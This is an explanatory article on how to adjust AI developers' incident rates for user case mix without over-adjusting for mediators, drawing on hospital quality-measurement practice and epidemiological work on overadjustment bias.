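# Over-adjustment in comparisons of AI safety records: which differences between developers to adjust for and which to leave in

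## What does it mean to adjust an AI safety record, and when is adjustment too much?

A developer's safety record consists of the incidents that observers attribute to its product over a period and how much the product was used in that time. An incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system harms someone or nearly does. When two developers' records differ, one product may be more dangerous than the other, or it may have users who would run a higher risk with any product. Analysts account for the second possibility by adjustment, which means any method of comparing developers as if some factor were equal between them. They can split the data into groups (stratification), fit a regression, leave cases out (restriction), or choose what to divide the incident count by.

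Hospital comparisons raise the same difficulty, since a hospital that admits sicker patients will have more deaths even if its doctors are good. Analysts usually deal with this by adjusting for case mix. For an AI product, case mix means the traits that users and their tasks already have when they reach the product and that affect the risk of an incident. Over-adjustment is adjustment that moves an estimate away from the effect the analyst wants to measure. It usually happens when the analyst also adjusts for something the developer caused, and it can make a dangerous product's incidents look like the result of having riskier users.

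### The records that exist in late 2026

Some developers publish rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures describe the state of the users, not harm that ChatGPT caused. The company reported ChatGPT's own failures in live traffic only as relative changes. Replies that fell short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent, but it did not state the starting rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a figure closer to an incident rate, since the company expected about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its GPT-5.6 Sol model to violate its harassment policy. But this is a forecast made before release, and it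 counts what the model writes, whether or not anyone is harmed.

Other disclosures give only counts. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026) and 690,000 in the half-year before that (Anthropic, 2025). The latest rise, nearly eightfold from one half-year to the next, could come from more abuse, more accounts or better detection, and the page doesn't give a total number of accounts to compare it with.

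Outside the companies, the best-known sources are the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both draw on news reports, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, but the database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD keeps a separate category for hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident. Regulators also receive reports. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. California has its own reporting law. As TIME noted, though, only the most serious or safety-critical events meet the EU and Californian thresholds, so these reports can't be used to calculate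 a rate for ordinary failures.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Ranking companies by their incident counts in the databases tells us little about their safety. In one edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI accounted for 14% and Meta for 10% of the incidents since 2015 that involved the ten most-reported developers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. MIT's researchers observed that OpenAI's numbers rose steeply in 2023, after the public launch of ChatGPT. Growth in use would produce such a rise even if the risk per conversation had stayed flat or fallen. The researchers also could not identify the developer in almost half of the reported incidents.

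*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three influences on a raw incident count: the true frequency of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and how readily people notice and report harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index figures of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. That may be right, but the count would have risen in the same way if use had more than doubled and nothing else had changed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, is more careful and makes no claims about prevalence.

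An incident rate divides the number of incidents by a unit of use, such as messages, conversations or users, and the choice of unit can itself act as an adjustment. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls self-driving cars the one field where calculating such a rate is largely not a problem, because companies must report crashes and regulators can see the miles driven. In other fields, researchers have used rough substitutes for measured use. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, and let the total decay with a half-life of 24 months. For frontier AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, had to construct an index of usage before plotting incidents against it.

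Even a rate can depend on who a developer's users are. A case-mix-adjusted comparison of general-purpose AI developers would address this, but none is readily found in public, though one may exist. The closest example compares models from a single company. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses before releases. The company takes real conversations with a model already in service, cuts each one off after a chosen user message, and has a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then labels that reply. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, it predicted about the same overall level of disallowed content from both, but a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% with the newer model. Differences between users could not explain that rise,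 because both models replied to the same users.

Williams and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use public chat collections to run such audits across providers. Using public data makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts from a public collection called WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent data. An error that large would obscure a modest difference between two developers, unless the errors were in the same direction for both.

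### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether adjusting for a factor helps or harms a comparison depends on what the factor causes and what causes it. A causal diagram shows these relationships by drawing an arrow from each factor to the factors the analyst assumes it causes. In all the diagrams below, an arrow from the developer's product to the incident represents whatever the product does to make incidents more or less likely.

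If a person is already in a mental health crisis, the crisis may affect which chatbot they pick, perhaps because one is free and known for being sympathetic. The crisis also raises the chance that a conversation ends badly. This makes it a confounder, a factor that influences both which developer's product is used and the risk of an incident, without being caused by the developer. If a comparison doesn't adjust for the crisis, the product that attracts people in crisis will look worse than it is.

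Suppose one developer detects signs of distress in a conversation and passes it to a safer model, as OpenAI said in 2025 it had begun to do with sensitive conversations. This re-routing is a mediator, a factor that the developer's choices change and that in turn changes the risk of an incident. If an analyst compares only conversations that were not re-routed, the developer gets no credit for the safeguard.

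A collider is a variable in a causal diagram with arrows pointing into it from two or more others. Suppose journalists cover every incident at a famous developer but only fatal ones at an obscure developer. Press coverage is then a collider, because both the developer and the severity of the incident affect it. Suppose also that incidents are equally severe at both companies. Anyone who looks only at covered incidents will find that all of the obscure developer's were fatal and most of the famous one's were not, and may conclude that the obscure product is deadlier. Holding the collider fixed, here by looking only at incidents in a news-based database, created the association between developer and severity. The real bias is surely milder, but it exists. *Whose Risks Count?* acknowledges that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

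Because confounders differ from mediators, "the difference in safety" can refer to two quantities. The total effect is the whole difference in incidents that results, through every path, from using one developer's product instead of another's. The direct effect is the part that remains when the analyst holds a named mediator fixed. An engineer who wants to know whether the re-routing or the model itself prevents harm has good reason to estimate a direct effect. A parent choosing a chatbot, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect, normally needs the total effect, since people use the whole product.

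OpenAI's simulations fall somewhere between the two. The saved conversation includes the older model's replies, so the comparison leaves out anything the newer model would have done earlier to calm or inflame the exchange. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, which suggests that this omission matters little when comparing successive OpenAI models. It may matter more when comparing products from different companies, which may steer conversations in more different directions.

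### An adjustment that works

Suppose that developers A and B are equally safe for any given kind of user. Each has 1 incident per 10,000 conversations with ordinary users and 10 per 10,000 with users who arrive in crisis. But crisis users account for 10% of A's conversations and only 2% of B's. These invented figures give the following results for a million conversations with each developer.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
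|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ordinary users | 900,000 | 980,000 |
| Conversations with users in crisis | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Incidents among ordinary users | 90 | 98 |
| Incidents among users in crisis | 100 | 20 |
| All incidents | 190 | 118 |
| Crude rate per 10,000 conversations | 1.9 | 1.18 |

A's crude rate is 61% higher than B's, but nobody would become safer by moving from A to B. To adjust, the analyst can apply each developer's two rates to the same mix of users, say 6% in crisis. Both developers then have a rate of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.54 incidents per 10,000.

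The result can also be presented as an observed-to-expected ratio, which is a developer's actual incidents divided by the number predicted for its case mix at a reference level of safety. If the reference is 1 incident per 10,000 for ordinary users and 10 per 10,000 for users in crisis, the prediction is 190 incidents for A and 118 for B. Both ratios equal 1. A ratio of 1.5 would mean 50% more incidents than the case mix explains.

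The justification for adjusting a safety record is the one that CMS, the US agency responsible for Medicare, gives for hospitals in *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023). If providers treat everyone alike and sicker patients still fare worse, choosing a provider by its unadjusted score would not improve anyone's outcome.

How much case mix matters depends on how concentrated the risk is. The shares in the example are far above OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT. If only 0.15% of conversations involved a crisis, and the risk in them were ten times the risk in other conversations, they would raise the overall rate by a little over 1%, which is too small to matter much. But some incidents, such as a bad reply to a suicidal user, rarely happen outside a crisis. A developer with five times the share of crisis users should expect nearly five times the rate of such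 incidents.

### The same arithmetic on the wrong factor

In a version of the example with one fact changed, A and B start with the same kinds of users, of whom 2% arrive in crisis. A has designed its chatbot to encourage attachment, and some people withdraw from their friends and get worse as they use it. By the time an analyst sorts the conversations, 10% of A's involve a user in crisis, while B's share is still 2%.

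The numbers in the table don't change, so the adjusted rates are still both 1.54 and the observed-to-expected ratios are still 1. But now 72 of A's 190 incidents would not have happened if the same people had used B. The total effect of using A is 0.72 extra incidents per 10,000 conversations, and the direct effect, with the user's state held fixed, is zero. An analyst who adjusts for the crisis has computed the direct effect, and will mislead anyone who takes it for the total effect.

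No statistical test of the table can distinguish the two explanations, because both produce the same table. Telling them apart requires knowing when the crisis began and what caused it. OpenAI's published figures have the same ambiguity. The company estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but nobody can tell from that percentage how many were already lonely when they started using it and how many became attached because of how the product behaves.

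Real cases will often be mixed. Suppose 6% of A's conversations involve users who arrived in crisis and another 4% involve users whom the product drove into crisis, while all of B's 2% arrived in crisis. The analyst should then predict A's incidents from its users' condition on arrival, using B's rates as the reference. That gives 94 expected incidents among users who arrived well and 60 among those who arrived in crisis, or 154 in all. A's observed-to-expected ratio is 190 divided by 154, or 1.23. The adjustment correctly removes half of the original gap of 72 incidents and leaves the half that A caused. The calculation needs a record of each user's condition at the start of the conversation, much as CMS wants hospital risk factors to be present at the start of care, so a label that a classifier attaches after the conversation is not enough.

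## Why do hospital comparisons leave out factors that the hospital controls?

People who compare hospitals have long had to separate the conditions that patients arrive with from the ones that providers cause, and they do so mainly by timing. CMS tells designers of quality measures for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, that risk factors should be present at the start of care. Otherwise a designer may mistakenly adjust for a problem that bad care produced.

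CMS gives the example of kidney failure, which a designer might include in a model that predicts hospital deaths. If a patient arrives with failing kidneys, the hospital should get credit for taking on a harder case. But if poor care caused the kidneys to fail after admission, CMS considers it inappropriate to adjust for the kidney failure. The diagnosis may be identical in both cases and may predict death equally well.

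Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients who would each have a 5% risk of dying under ordinary care, so the expected number of deaths is 50. Its staff give 40 of them the wrong dose of a drug. Their kidneys fail, their risk of dying rises to 20%, and about 56 patients die in all. The hospital's observed-to-expected ratio is 1.12. But a model that adjusts for kidney failure even when it develops after admission will predict 48 deaths among the 960 unharmed patients and 8 among the other 40. The ratio then falls to 1, because the injuries have raised the expected number of deaths to 56.

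*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a white paper that six statisticians wrote for CMS, gives a similar example. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, may be a strong predictor of death when it develops after admission. But it may also result from badly coordinated care, and adjusting for it would give the hospital a "pass" for patients who developed it.

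The committee sorted the factors that analysts might adjust for into three groups. Everyone it knew of agreed that analysts must use patients' health before admission and must not use events after admission, such as infections caught in the hospital or the length of the stay. People disagreed about whether to use attributes of the hospital itself, such as its size or whether it has a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, but nobody wanted those attributes to influence the expected number of deaths. If a special cardiac unit saves lives, the hospital's score should show that benefit. If the model predicted fewer deaths for hospitals with such a unit, the score would no longer show it.

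Ash and colleagues would include the cardiac unit if the model's purpose were to predict a patient's own chance of dying at each hospital. Someone deciding where to have heart surgery wants that prediction, and an observed-to-expected ratio doesn't provide it. In the committee's illustration, 6% of patients die at a hospital with mostly low-risk patients and 16% die at a referral hospital with very sick patients, but both hospitals have a ratio of 1 because both perform as expected for the patients they treat. One of them might still be much better for a particular kind of patient.

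Ash and colleagues note that in court, too, expert witnesses who use regression to look for discrimination at a company typically have to leave out variables that the employer controls, such as rank or job title. If a company passes women over for promotion, comparing the pay of men and women of equal rank will miss the discrimination that works through promotion.

### Where the start of care ends

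A rule that adjusts only for factors present at the start of care needs a cut-off time. CMS's *Risk Adjustment* (2017) suggests, as an example, counting risk factors present within 24 hours of admission. That gives doctors time to examine the patient and get test results, but an injury from treatment in the first few hours could also be counted in the case mix. An earlier cut-off would make that error less likely but could miss conditions the patient arrived with.

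CMS also wants outcomes assessed over a standard period, such as 30 days, unless the measure accounts for how long each person was at risk. Length of stay varies between hospitals and is partly the hospital's decision, so a measure that counted only deaths in the hospital would favour hospitals that discharge dying patients early.

### Old illnesses and new complications

The timing rule works only if the records show when each condition began. A hospital's bill to Medicare lists the diagnoses from the whole stay, and for years it didn't have to show which of them the patient already had on arrival. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims to Inform Hospital Quality Measure Risk* (Triche, Xin and colleagues, 2021) describes how CMS's models for deaths and readmissions handle this. They count any relevant diagnosis from the 12 months before admission. If a diagnosis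 appears only on the bill for the current stay, they count it unless it could be a complication of care.

This avoids most over-adjustment, but it can make a hospital look worse than it should. Some patients arrive already having a condition that is on the list of possible complications, and if nobody recorded it in the previous year, the model doesn't adjust for the extra risk.

In 2007 CMS began requiring most hospitals to mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. Triche and colleagues tested how using those marks would change the results of CMS's models of deaths and readmissions. They used Medicare records for patients aged 65 or over who were admitted with a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia between July 2015 and June 2018. They ran the models for each condition twice, first with the cautious list and then with the marks. In the second run, they used the list wherever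 a hospital had left the marks out.

With the marks, the models could include more illnesses. For deaths from pneumonia, the average number of illnesses per patient rose from 8.1 to 9.3. The researchers then ranked the hospitals and divided them into fifths. The figures below leave out critical access hospitals, a category of small, mostly rural hospitals that don't have to supply the marks.

| Measure | Hospitals | Moved by one fifth | Moved by two fifths |
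|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths after heart attack | 2,352 | 26.4% | 0.6% |
| Deaths after heart failure | 3,056 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Deaths after pneumonia | 3,156 | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| Readmissions after heart attack | 2,183 | 9.6% | 0 |
| Readmissions after heart failure | 3,076 | 7.3% | 0 |
| Readmissions after pneumonia | 3,166 | 9.6% | 0 |

More than a quarter of hospitals changed places on two of the three mortality measures, although their death rates changed only slightly on average. *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG*, a study of heart bypass patients in California, also mentions earlier work by the same researchers in which dating the diagnoses substantially affected mortality rankings.

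Both of the models that Triche and colleagues compared try to leave complications out, so the shifts in the table don't measure the error that over-adjustment causes. They show the effect of leaving out diagnoses that might be complications when nobody knows which ones patients had on arrival. An analyst who adjusted for every diagnosis from the stay would make the opposite error, and this study didn't measure its size.

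The marks also improved the models' predictions, most of all for deaths after a heart attack, where the C statistic rose from 0.728 to 0.774. The C statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But better prediction doesn't by itself make a comparison fairer. Adding cardiogenic shock or hospital infections would probably improve the predictions too, but it would make the ranking worse. Ash and colleagues say that the modeller's goal is the best model that doesn't adjust for what happens to patients after admission, which will usually predict less well than the best model that can.

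Much then depends on the accuracy of the marks, which the hospital supplies. Triche and colleagues did not check this themselves, but they cite one study in which the marks agreed with a review of the medical records in 74.3% of cases and an Australian one in which 93.4% agreed. If a hospital marks a complication as an existing illness, deliberately or not, the comparison treats the patient as having arrived sicker, which makes the hospital look better than it should.

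CMS exempts some diagnoses from the requirement to mark whether they were present on admission. In *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models From Medicare*, a panel of clinicians reviewed the list of exempt diagnoses and removed every condition with significant potential to be a complication of care. One was an encounter for palliative care, which a patient may already need on arrival or may need because the treatment failed.

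### What patients bring and what providers do

Dates can't settle every case, because providers also influence factors that aren't complications. The National Quality Forum, which reviews and endorses measures of health-care quality, addressed this in guidance it drafted for CMS, *Developing and Testing Risk Adjustment Models for Social and Functional Status-Related Risk* (2022). The guidance recommends that designers start with a conceptual model, much like a causal diagram, that shows how patients' traits and providers' actions lead to the outcome and which factors the provider could influence. Designers should build this model before they test anything on data, and they should not rely on statistical significance alone to decide what goes into the final model.

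In the guidance's example, an analyst may adjust for a patient's language, which the patient brings with them, but should not adjust for translation services, which the provider offers or fails to offer. Suppose two hospitals have the same share of patients who don't speak English, and only one employs interpreters. Adjusting for language leaves the comparison between them intact, but adjusting for whether a patient had an interpreter would remove the benefit of employing interpreters, which a quality measure should pick up.

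In *Adjusting Client-Level Risks Impacts on Home Care Organization Ranking*, Wagner, Schaffert and Dratva (2021) had to make the same distinction for Swiss organisations that send nurses to people's homes. They compared the organisations on urinary incontinence that began or got worse between two routine assessments. They used records from 2017 and 2018 for 12,652 clients of 76 organisations, and took each client's risk factors from the earlier assessment.

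Wagner and colleagues left out delirium (sudden, severe confusion) and constipation, although both appear in the literature as risk factors. According to clinical guidelines, nurses can manage these conditions, so the researchers thought that they reflected poor care more than risk. This test is stricter than CMS's. Delirium at the earlier assessment came before the outcome, so a rule based only on timing might have allowed adjustment for it, but the researchers also asked whether the provider could have done something about it.

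Their stricter test makes sense for home care because the data don't clearly separate a client's condition before care from the effects of that care. Nurses assess clients when they join and then every three to six months. The study used each client's latest assessment in 2018 and the one before it, so for many clients the earlier assessment probably came after months of visits from the same organisation. Confusion or constipation recorded at that point may already be a result of its care. But under this test, an organisation that takes on someone who is already delirious gets no credit for the added risk.

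Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what a home-care nurse can influence, since nurses have less control in a client's home than in a hospital. Their final model includes eight factors, some of which the organisation might influence. It can't affect a client's age or sex, but an unsteady gait or a hospital stay in the previous 90 days could partly reflect how well it had looked after the client up to then.

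Similarly, when someone has used a chatbot for months, their condition at the start of today's conversation may result partly from earlier conversations with the same product. An analyst who wants to adjust only for what users bring to the product may therefore need to know their condition when they first signed up.

The adjustment changed the Swiss rankings. Wagner and colleagues ranked the 70 organisations that had at least ten clients and divided them into thirds, first by raw rates and then by adjusted rates. Fourteen moved to a different third, seven to a better one and seven to a worse one. The researchers conclude that the raw ranking would have misplaced 20% of the organisations.

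That conclusion may be too strong, because it assumes that the adjusted ranking is correct. The model had only fair predictive power (a C statistic of 0.658), and the records had no usable data on diagnoses such as diabetes. Only 12 of the 70 organisations differed from the average by more than chance could explain, so many of those that changed places may never have had a clear place in the ranking. The 14 moves also show the effect of the whole adjustment, not how much it mattered to leave out delirium and constipation.

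### The dispute over hospital volume

A hospital's volume is the number of patients it treats for a given condition or with a given procedure. Ash and colleagues found volume the most contentious hospital attribute, even though everyone agreed to keep it out of the expected number of deaths. If surgeons who rarely perform an operation do it worse, their patients are in more danger. Raising the expected number of deaths at low-volume hospitals would hide that danger, because a ratio of 1 would then mean only that a hospital was typical for its volume.

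The argument is about the observed deaths, the other half of the ratio. Many hospitals have so few cases that their raw results are mostly luck. In 2006 the median US hospital treated 15 Medicare patients for heart attacks, and a quarter treated fewer than five. A hospital with two such patients can only have a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The national rate was about 16%, and the committee thought it extremely unlikely that any hospital's true rate was below 5% or above 25%.

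CMS therefore uses a model that moves each hospital's raw figure towards the national average, and moves it further the fewer cases the hospital has. This adjustment, called shrinkage, makes the estimates more accurate on the whole, but a very small hospital ends up with a ratio close to 1 almost regardless of what happened to its patients.

Critics objected that shrinking a small hospital's result towards the national average hides bad hospitals. Their main argument drew on a 2010 paper by Silber and colleagues, which found lower quality at hospitals with lower volume. If small hospitals tend to be worse, the national average is too generous an estimate for a small hospital with little data. The critics wanted to shrink its result towards the average for hospitals of similar volume instead.

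As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose low-volume hospitals have an average ratio of 1.3, and one hospital has so few patients that its estimate gives 90% weight to the target and 10% to its own result.

| Hospital's own raw ratio | Estimate with a target of 1.0 | Estimate with a target of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

A hospital whose patients die 50% more often than expected looks nearly normal with the national target. With the low-volume target, a small hospital that has done well so far looks 25% worse than expected because other small hospitals do badly. The committee objected to using volume alone for this second reason, and suggested that combining it with other attributes might identify the small hospitals that perform well.

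The committee's second objection was that volume may be a result of quality as well as a cause of it. Hospitals may improve with practice, but a hospital with a poor record may also lose patients. The committee described volume as an independent predictor of quality in the first case and as part of the causal pathway to the outcome in the second. If the second effect is important, shrinking a hospital's score towards the average for low-volume hospitals brings its past reputation into its current score, and a hospital that has since improved could still be scored lower because of its old record.

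Third, the case-mix adjustment may work badly for small, low-volume hospitals. Large hospitals supply most of the data, so the risk model fits their patients best. Small hospitals may look worse partly because the model underestimates how ill their patients are, and a low-volume target would then build that error into their scores.

The committee neither endorsed nor rejected volume as a target and asked for more research. It was more comfortable with two related measures. It saw a strong case for using the number of beds, a fixed attribute that doesn't respond to quality the way volume does. It also thought volume from years before the assessment period was unlikely to cause problems. That seems right for the current period, because this year's care can't change last year's number of patients, but earlier volume could still reflect earlier quality.

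An analyst who compares AI developers will have the same difficulty with a company that has few users. Two incidents in a small user base are weak evidence about the product, and making the estimate more stable requires an assumption about what small developers are usually like.

### The dispute over patients' poverty

Poverty is harder to classify than kidney failure or volume. Patients are poor before they reach the hospital, so poverty passes the timing test. But poor patients may have worse outcomes partly because they lack food, transport or help at home and partly because they receive worse care.

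Suppose that nationally 15% of better-off patients and 20% of poor patients are readmitted within 30 days, and that a fifth of all patients are poor. The national rate is then 16%. A hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them poor, has 175 readmissions, exactly the number those two rates predict. A model that ignores poverty predicts 160, so the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions is 1.09. A model that includes poverty predicts 175, so the ratio is 1, and the dispute is about the 15 readmissions by which the predictions differ.

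The first argument for adjusting is that it is fairer. If patients would have been readmitted just as often after the same care at any other hospital, judging this hospital by its ratio of 1.09 blames it for its patients' circumstances. It could also lose money, because Medicare penalised a hospital whenever its readmission ratio exceeded 1, as Ash and colleagues described the law in 2012. Without adjustment, hospitals that serve the poor would lose money because of the patients they treat, and would then have less to spend on them. Supporters of adjustment also worry, the National Quality Forum reports, that providers will avoid disadvantaged patients to protect their scores. An unadjusted measure could then leave poor people with less access to care.

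Opponents reply that the 20% rate for poor patients includes the effects of any worse treatment those patients now get. If hospitals everywhere discharge them too early or explain their medicines badly, the resulting readmissions raise the rate that the model predicts for poor patients, and no hospital is marked down for those readmissions. Adjustment then sets a lower standard of care for poor patients and makes the problem harder to see. Opponents can also point to providers that have reduced the harm from poverty by helping patients with transport or food. To the extent that a provider can do this, it has some control over how poverty affects readmissions.

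Some providers can do more than others. The National Quality Forum calls the actions available to a provider its "locus of control". It contrasts a small rural practice, which may have little power over its patients' transport or food, with large urban organisations that may have both the money and the incentive to help. So the same adjustment could be fair to one provider and too lenient to another.

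The two sides would disagree less if they knew how large the gap between poor and better-off patients would be under equally good care, which neither ratio in the example measures. Comparing the two groups within the same hospital would help, because it removes the differences between the hospitals that each group uses. Ash and colleagues proposed a related method that predicts each patient's risk at a typical hospital. But a gap within one hospital could still arise because its staff treat poor patients worse.

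Race raises the same difficulty. Ash and colleagues noted that adjusting for race gives hospitals credit when their minority patients have worse outcomes, while omitting it may seem to penalise those hospitals, and they left the choice to CMS as a matter of policy. The National Quality Forum's panel could not agree and recommended deciding case by case.

### How the agencies have handled poverty

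Until 2014, the National Quality Forum prohibited measure designers from adjusting for social factors, because it feared that adjustment would mask inequities in care. An expert panel then recommended allowing it where there was both a plausible reason and a measurable relationship, and a trial period began in 2015. The 2022 guidance leaves the decision to designers, but anyone who adjusts a measure for a social factor must also specify how to report the results separately for patients with and without that factor.

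Separate reporting, or stratification, avoids part of the dispute. In the example above, the hospital would publish one readmission rate for its poor patients and another for the rest. Readers could compare each rate with that of the same group at other hospitals, and could still see the gap between the two. CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* makes the same general distinction, with adjustment for patient factors that are independent of the quality of care and stratification for those that are not. But each group is smaller than the whole, so the rates are less certain.

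The planning and evaluation office of the US health department made more definite recommendations in 2020. CMS summarises them by type of measure and by whether a programme only reports quality or also ties payment to it. The answers cover only adjustment for social factors, so "no" still allows adjustment for illness.

| Type of measure | Adjust for social factors when reporting quality? | Adjust for social factors when setting payment? |
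|---|---|---|
| Process (whether staff gave the right care) | No | No |
| Outcome | No | No |
| Patient experience | Yes | Yes |
| Resource use | No | Yes |
| Overall programme score | No | No |

An AI incident rate is closest to an outcome measure, and the office recommended against adjusting outcome measures whether or not money is at stake. Its recommendation depends on whether money is at stake only for measures of resource use.

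Payment rules can also account for patients' poverty without changing the quality score. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, Medicare's programme for reducing readmissions compares each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. This protects hospitals that serve the poor from penalties they would incur if compared with hospitals in rich areas. But if the whole group gives worse care, a comparison within the group won't show it, which is the weakness Ash and colleagues saw in comparing rural hospitals only with other rural hospitals.

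The National Quality Forum decides case by case whether measures should adjust for social factors, with one firm exception. Designers should not adjust for them when counting "never events", which are serious, largely preventable errors that point to a fault in the provider's safety systems. A patient's poverty may help to explain a readmission, but it doesn't excuse surgery on the wrong leg. Designers should instead report never events separately by social group.

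## How far can adjusting for a mediator distort a comparison, and in which direction?

Hospital analysts leave out complications because adjusting for them hides harm, but their rules don't show how much harm it can hide. A short formula gives the answer when effects are linear, meaning that each extra unit of a factor adds the same amount of risk:

total effect = d + (a × k)

Here d is the direct effect of using one developer's product instead of another's, a is the effect of that choice on the mediator, and k is the effect of the mediator on incidents.

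In the earlier example of a chatbot that encourages attachment, a is 0.08, because A's design raised the share of conversations with a user in crisis from 2% to 10%. d is 0, and k is 9, because a crisis adds 9 incidents per 10,000 conversations. The formula gives 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 extra incidents per 10,000 conversations, as before.

To see why adjustment leaves only d, let the developer variable be 1 for A and 0 for B, and suppose that

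mediator = a × developer + other causes

incidents = d × developer + k × mediator + other causes

Replacing the mediator with its own causes gives

incidents = (d + a × k) × developer + other causes

If the two developers' users were alike to begin with, a regression of incidents on the developer alone estimates the total effect, d + a × k. Adding the mediator removes the a × k part and leaves a developer coefficient of d, provided that the mediator and the incidents have no unmeasured cause in common. The error is therefore a × k, which can be as large as the total effect or larger.

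In *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) formally defined overadjustment bias as controlling for a mediator, or for a measured consequence of one, when estimating a total effect. Collecting ten times as many conversations would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't be an estimate of the total effect.

### When the analyst can measure the mediator only roughly

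Nobody can directly observe how dependent a user has become on a chatbot, but a classifier could score conversations for signs of dependence. Schisterman and colleagues call such a score a descending proxy, because it is a consequence of the mediator, in this case dependence. Adjusting for it removes part of the effect.

They worked out how much for a case with no direct effect. In terms of the chatbot, their model is

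dependence = a × developer + noise

score = b × dependence + noise

incidents = k × dependence + noise

The noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. The total effect is a × k, and b is the strength of the link from the mediator to the proxy.

Among users of a single product, dependence has a variance of 1. The score has a variance of b² + 1, of which b² comes from dependence and 1 from noise, and its covariance with dependence is b. So the best linear estimate of a user's dependence rises by b/(1 + b²) for each extra point of score.

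Users of A are more dependent than users of B by a on average, so their scores are higher by a × b. From that gap in scores, the regression infers a gap in dependence of a × b²/(1 + b²). The rest of the real gap, a/(1 + b²), stays with the developer. Multiplying by k gives

adjusted estimate = (a × k)/(1 + b²)

| Link from mediator to proxy (b) | Share of the effect that remains | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
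| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |

An analyst will rarely know b, but can estimate the share lost without it. The share equals the squared correlation, among users of one product, between the score and real dependence, even when the noise variances aren't 1. If a validation study found a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the score would remove about half of the effect that runs through dependence.

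A more accurate classifier makes the mistake of adjusting for a mediator worse, because the adjustment then removes more of the effect. Accuracy helps when the variable is a confounder, since it lets the analyst remove more of the bias.

Yes-or-no labels behave in much the same way. Suppose a classifier flags half the crisis conversations in the attachment example and nothing else, and the crises it misses are as risky as those it catches. A has 1.47 incidents per 10,000 unflagged conversations and B has 1.09, while both have 10 per 10,000 flagged conversations. If the analyst applies these rates to a common mix with 3% of conversations flagged, the difference between the developers is 0.37 per 10,000, about half the true 0.72.

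Adjusting for a cause of the mediator, rather than the mediator itself, need not bias the comparison. Suppose bereaved people become dependent on chatbots more easily, and both products have the same share of bereaved users. A's design still makes people more dependent than B's does, both among bereaved users and among everyone else. Schisterman and colleagues call such a factor an ascending proxy and show that adjusting for it doesn't bias the estimate, however strongly it affects the mediator.

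They use a separate term, "unnecessary adjustment", for adjustment that leaves the estimate correct on average and affects only its precision. In their linear simulations, such adjustment made the estimates slightly more precise.

### Birth weight and smoking

Schisterman and colleagues illustrated over-adjustment with records of babies born alive in the United States from 1999 to 2001. They left out California, which had no data on smoking, and any record that lacked the baby's weight or the mother's smoking status. Of the remaining 10,035,444 babies, 219 per 100,000 died within 28 days. About 12% of the mothers reported smoking.

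Smokers' babies were 2.49 times as likely to die as other babies. Stratifying by birth weight lowered the risk ratio to 2.03 and the risk difference from 274 to 228 deaths per 100,000. The ratio fell by 18%, but a ratio of 1 means no difference, so the excess risk fell proportionally more, from 149% to 103%.

Schisterman and colleagues warn that a change like this doesn't necessarily mean there is confounding, because the estimate would also have moved if adjusting for birth weight had removed part of the harm that smoking does. Smoking can slow a baby's growth in the womb, and birth weight is a rough measure of that growth. As in the attachment example, we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Many analysts still treat such a change as evidence of confounding and keep any factor that moves the estimate, which here would mean adjusting for birth weight.

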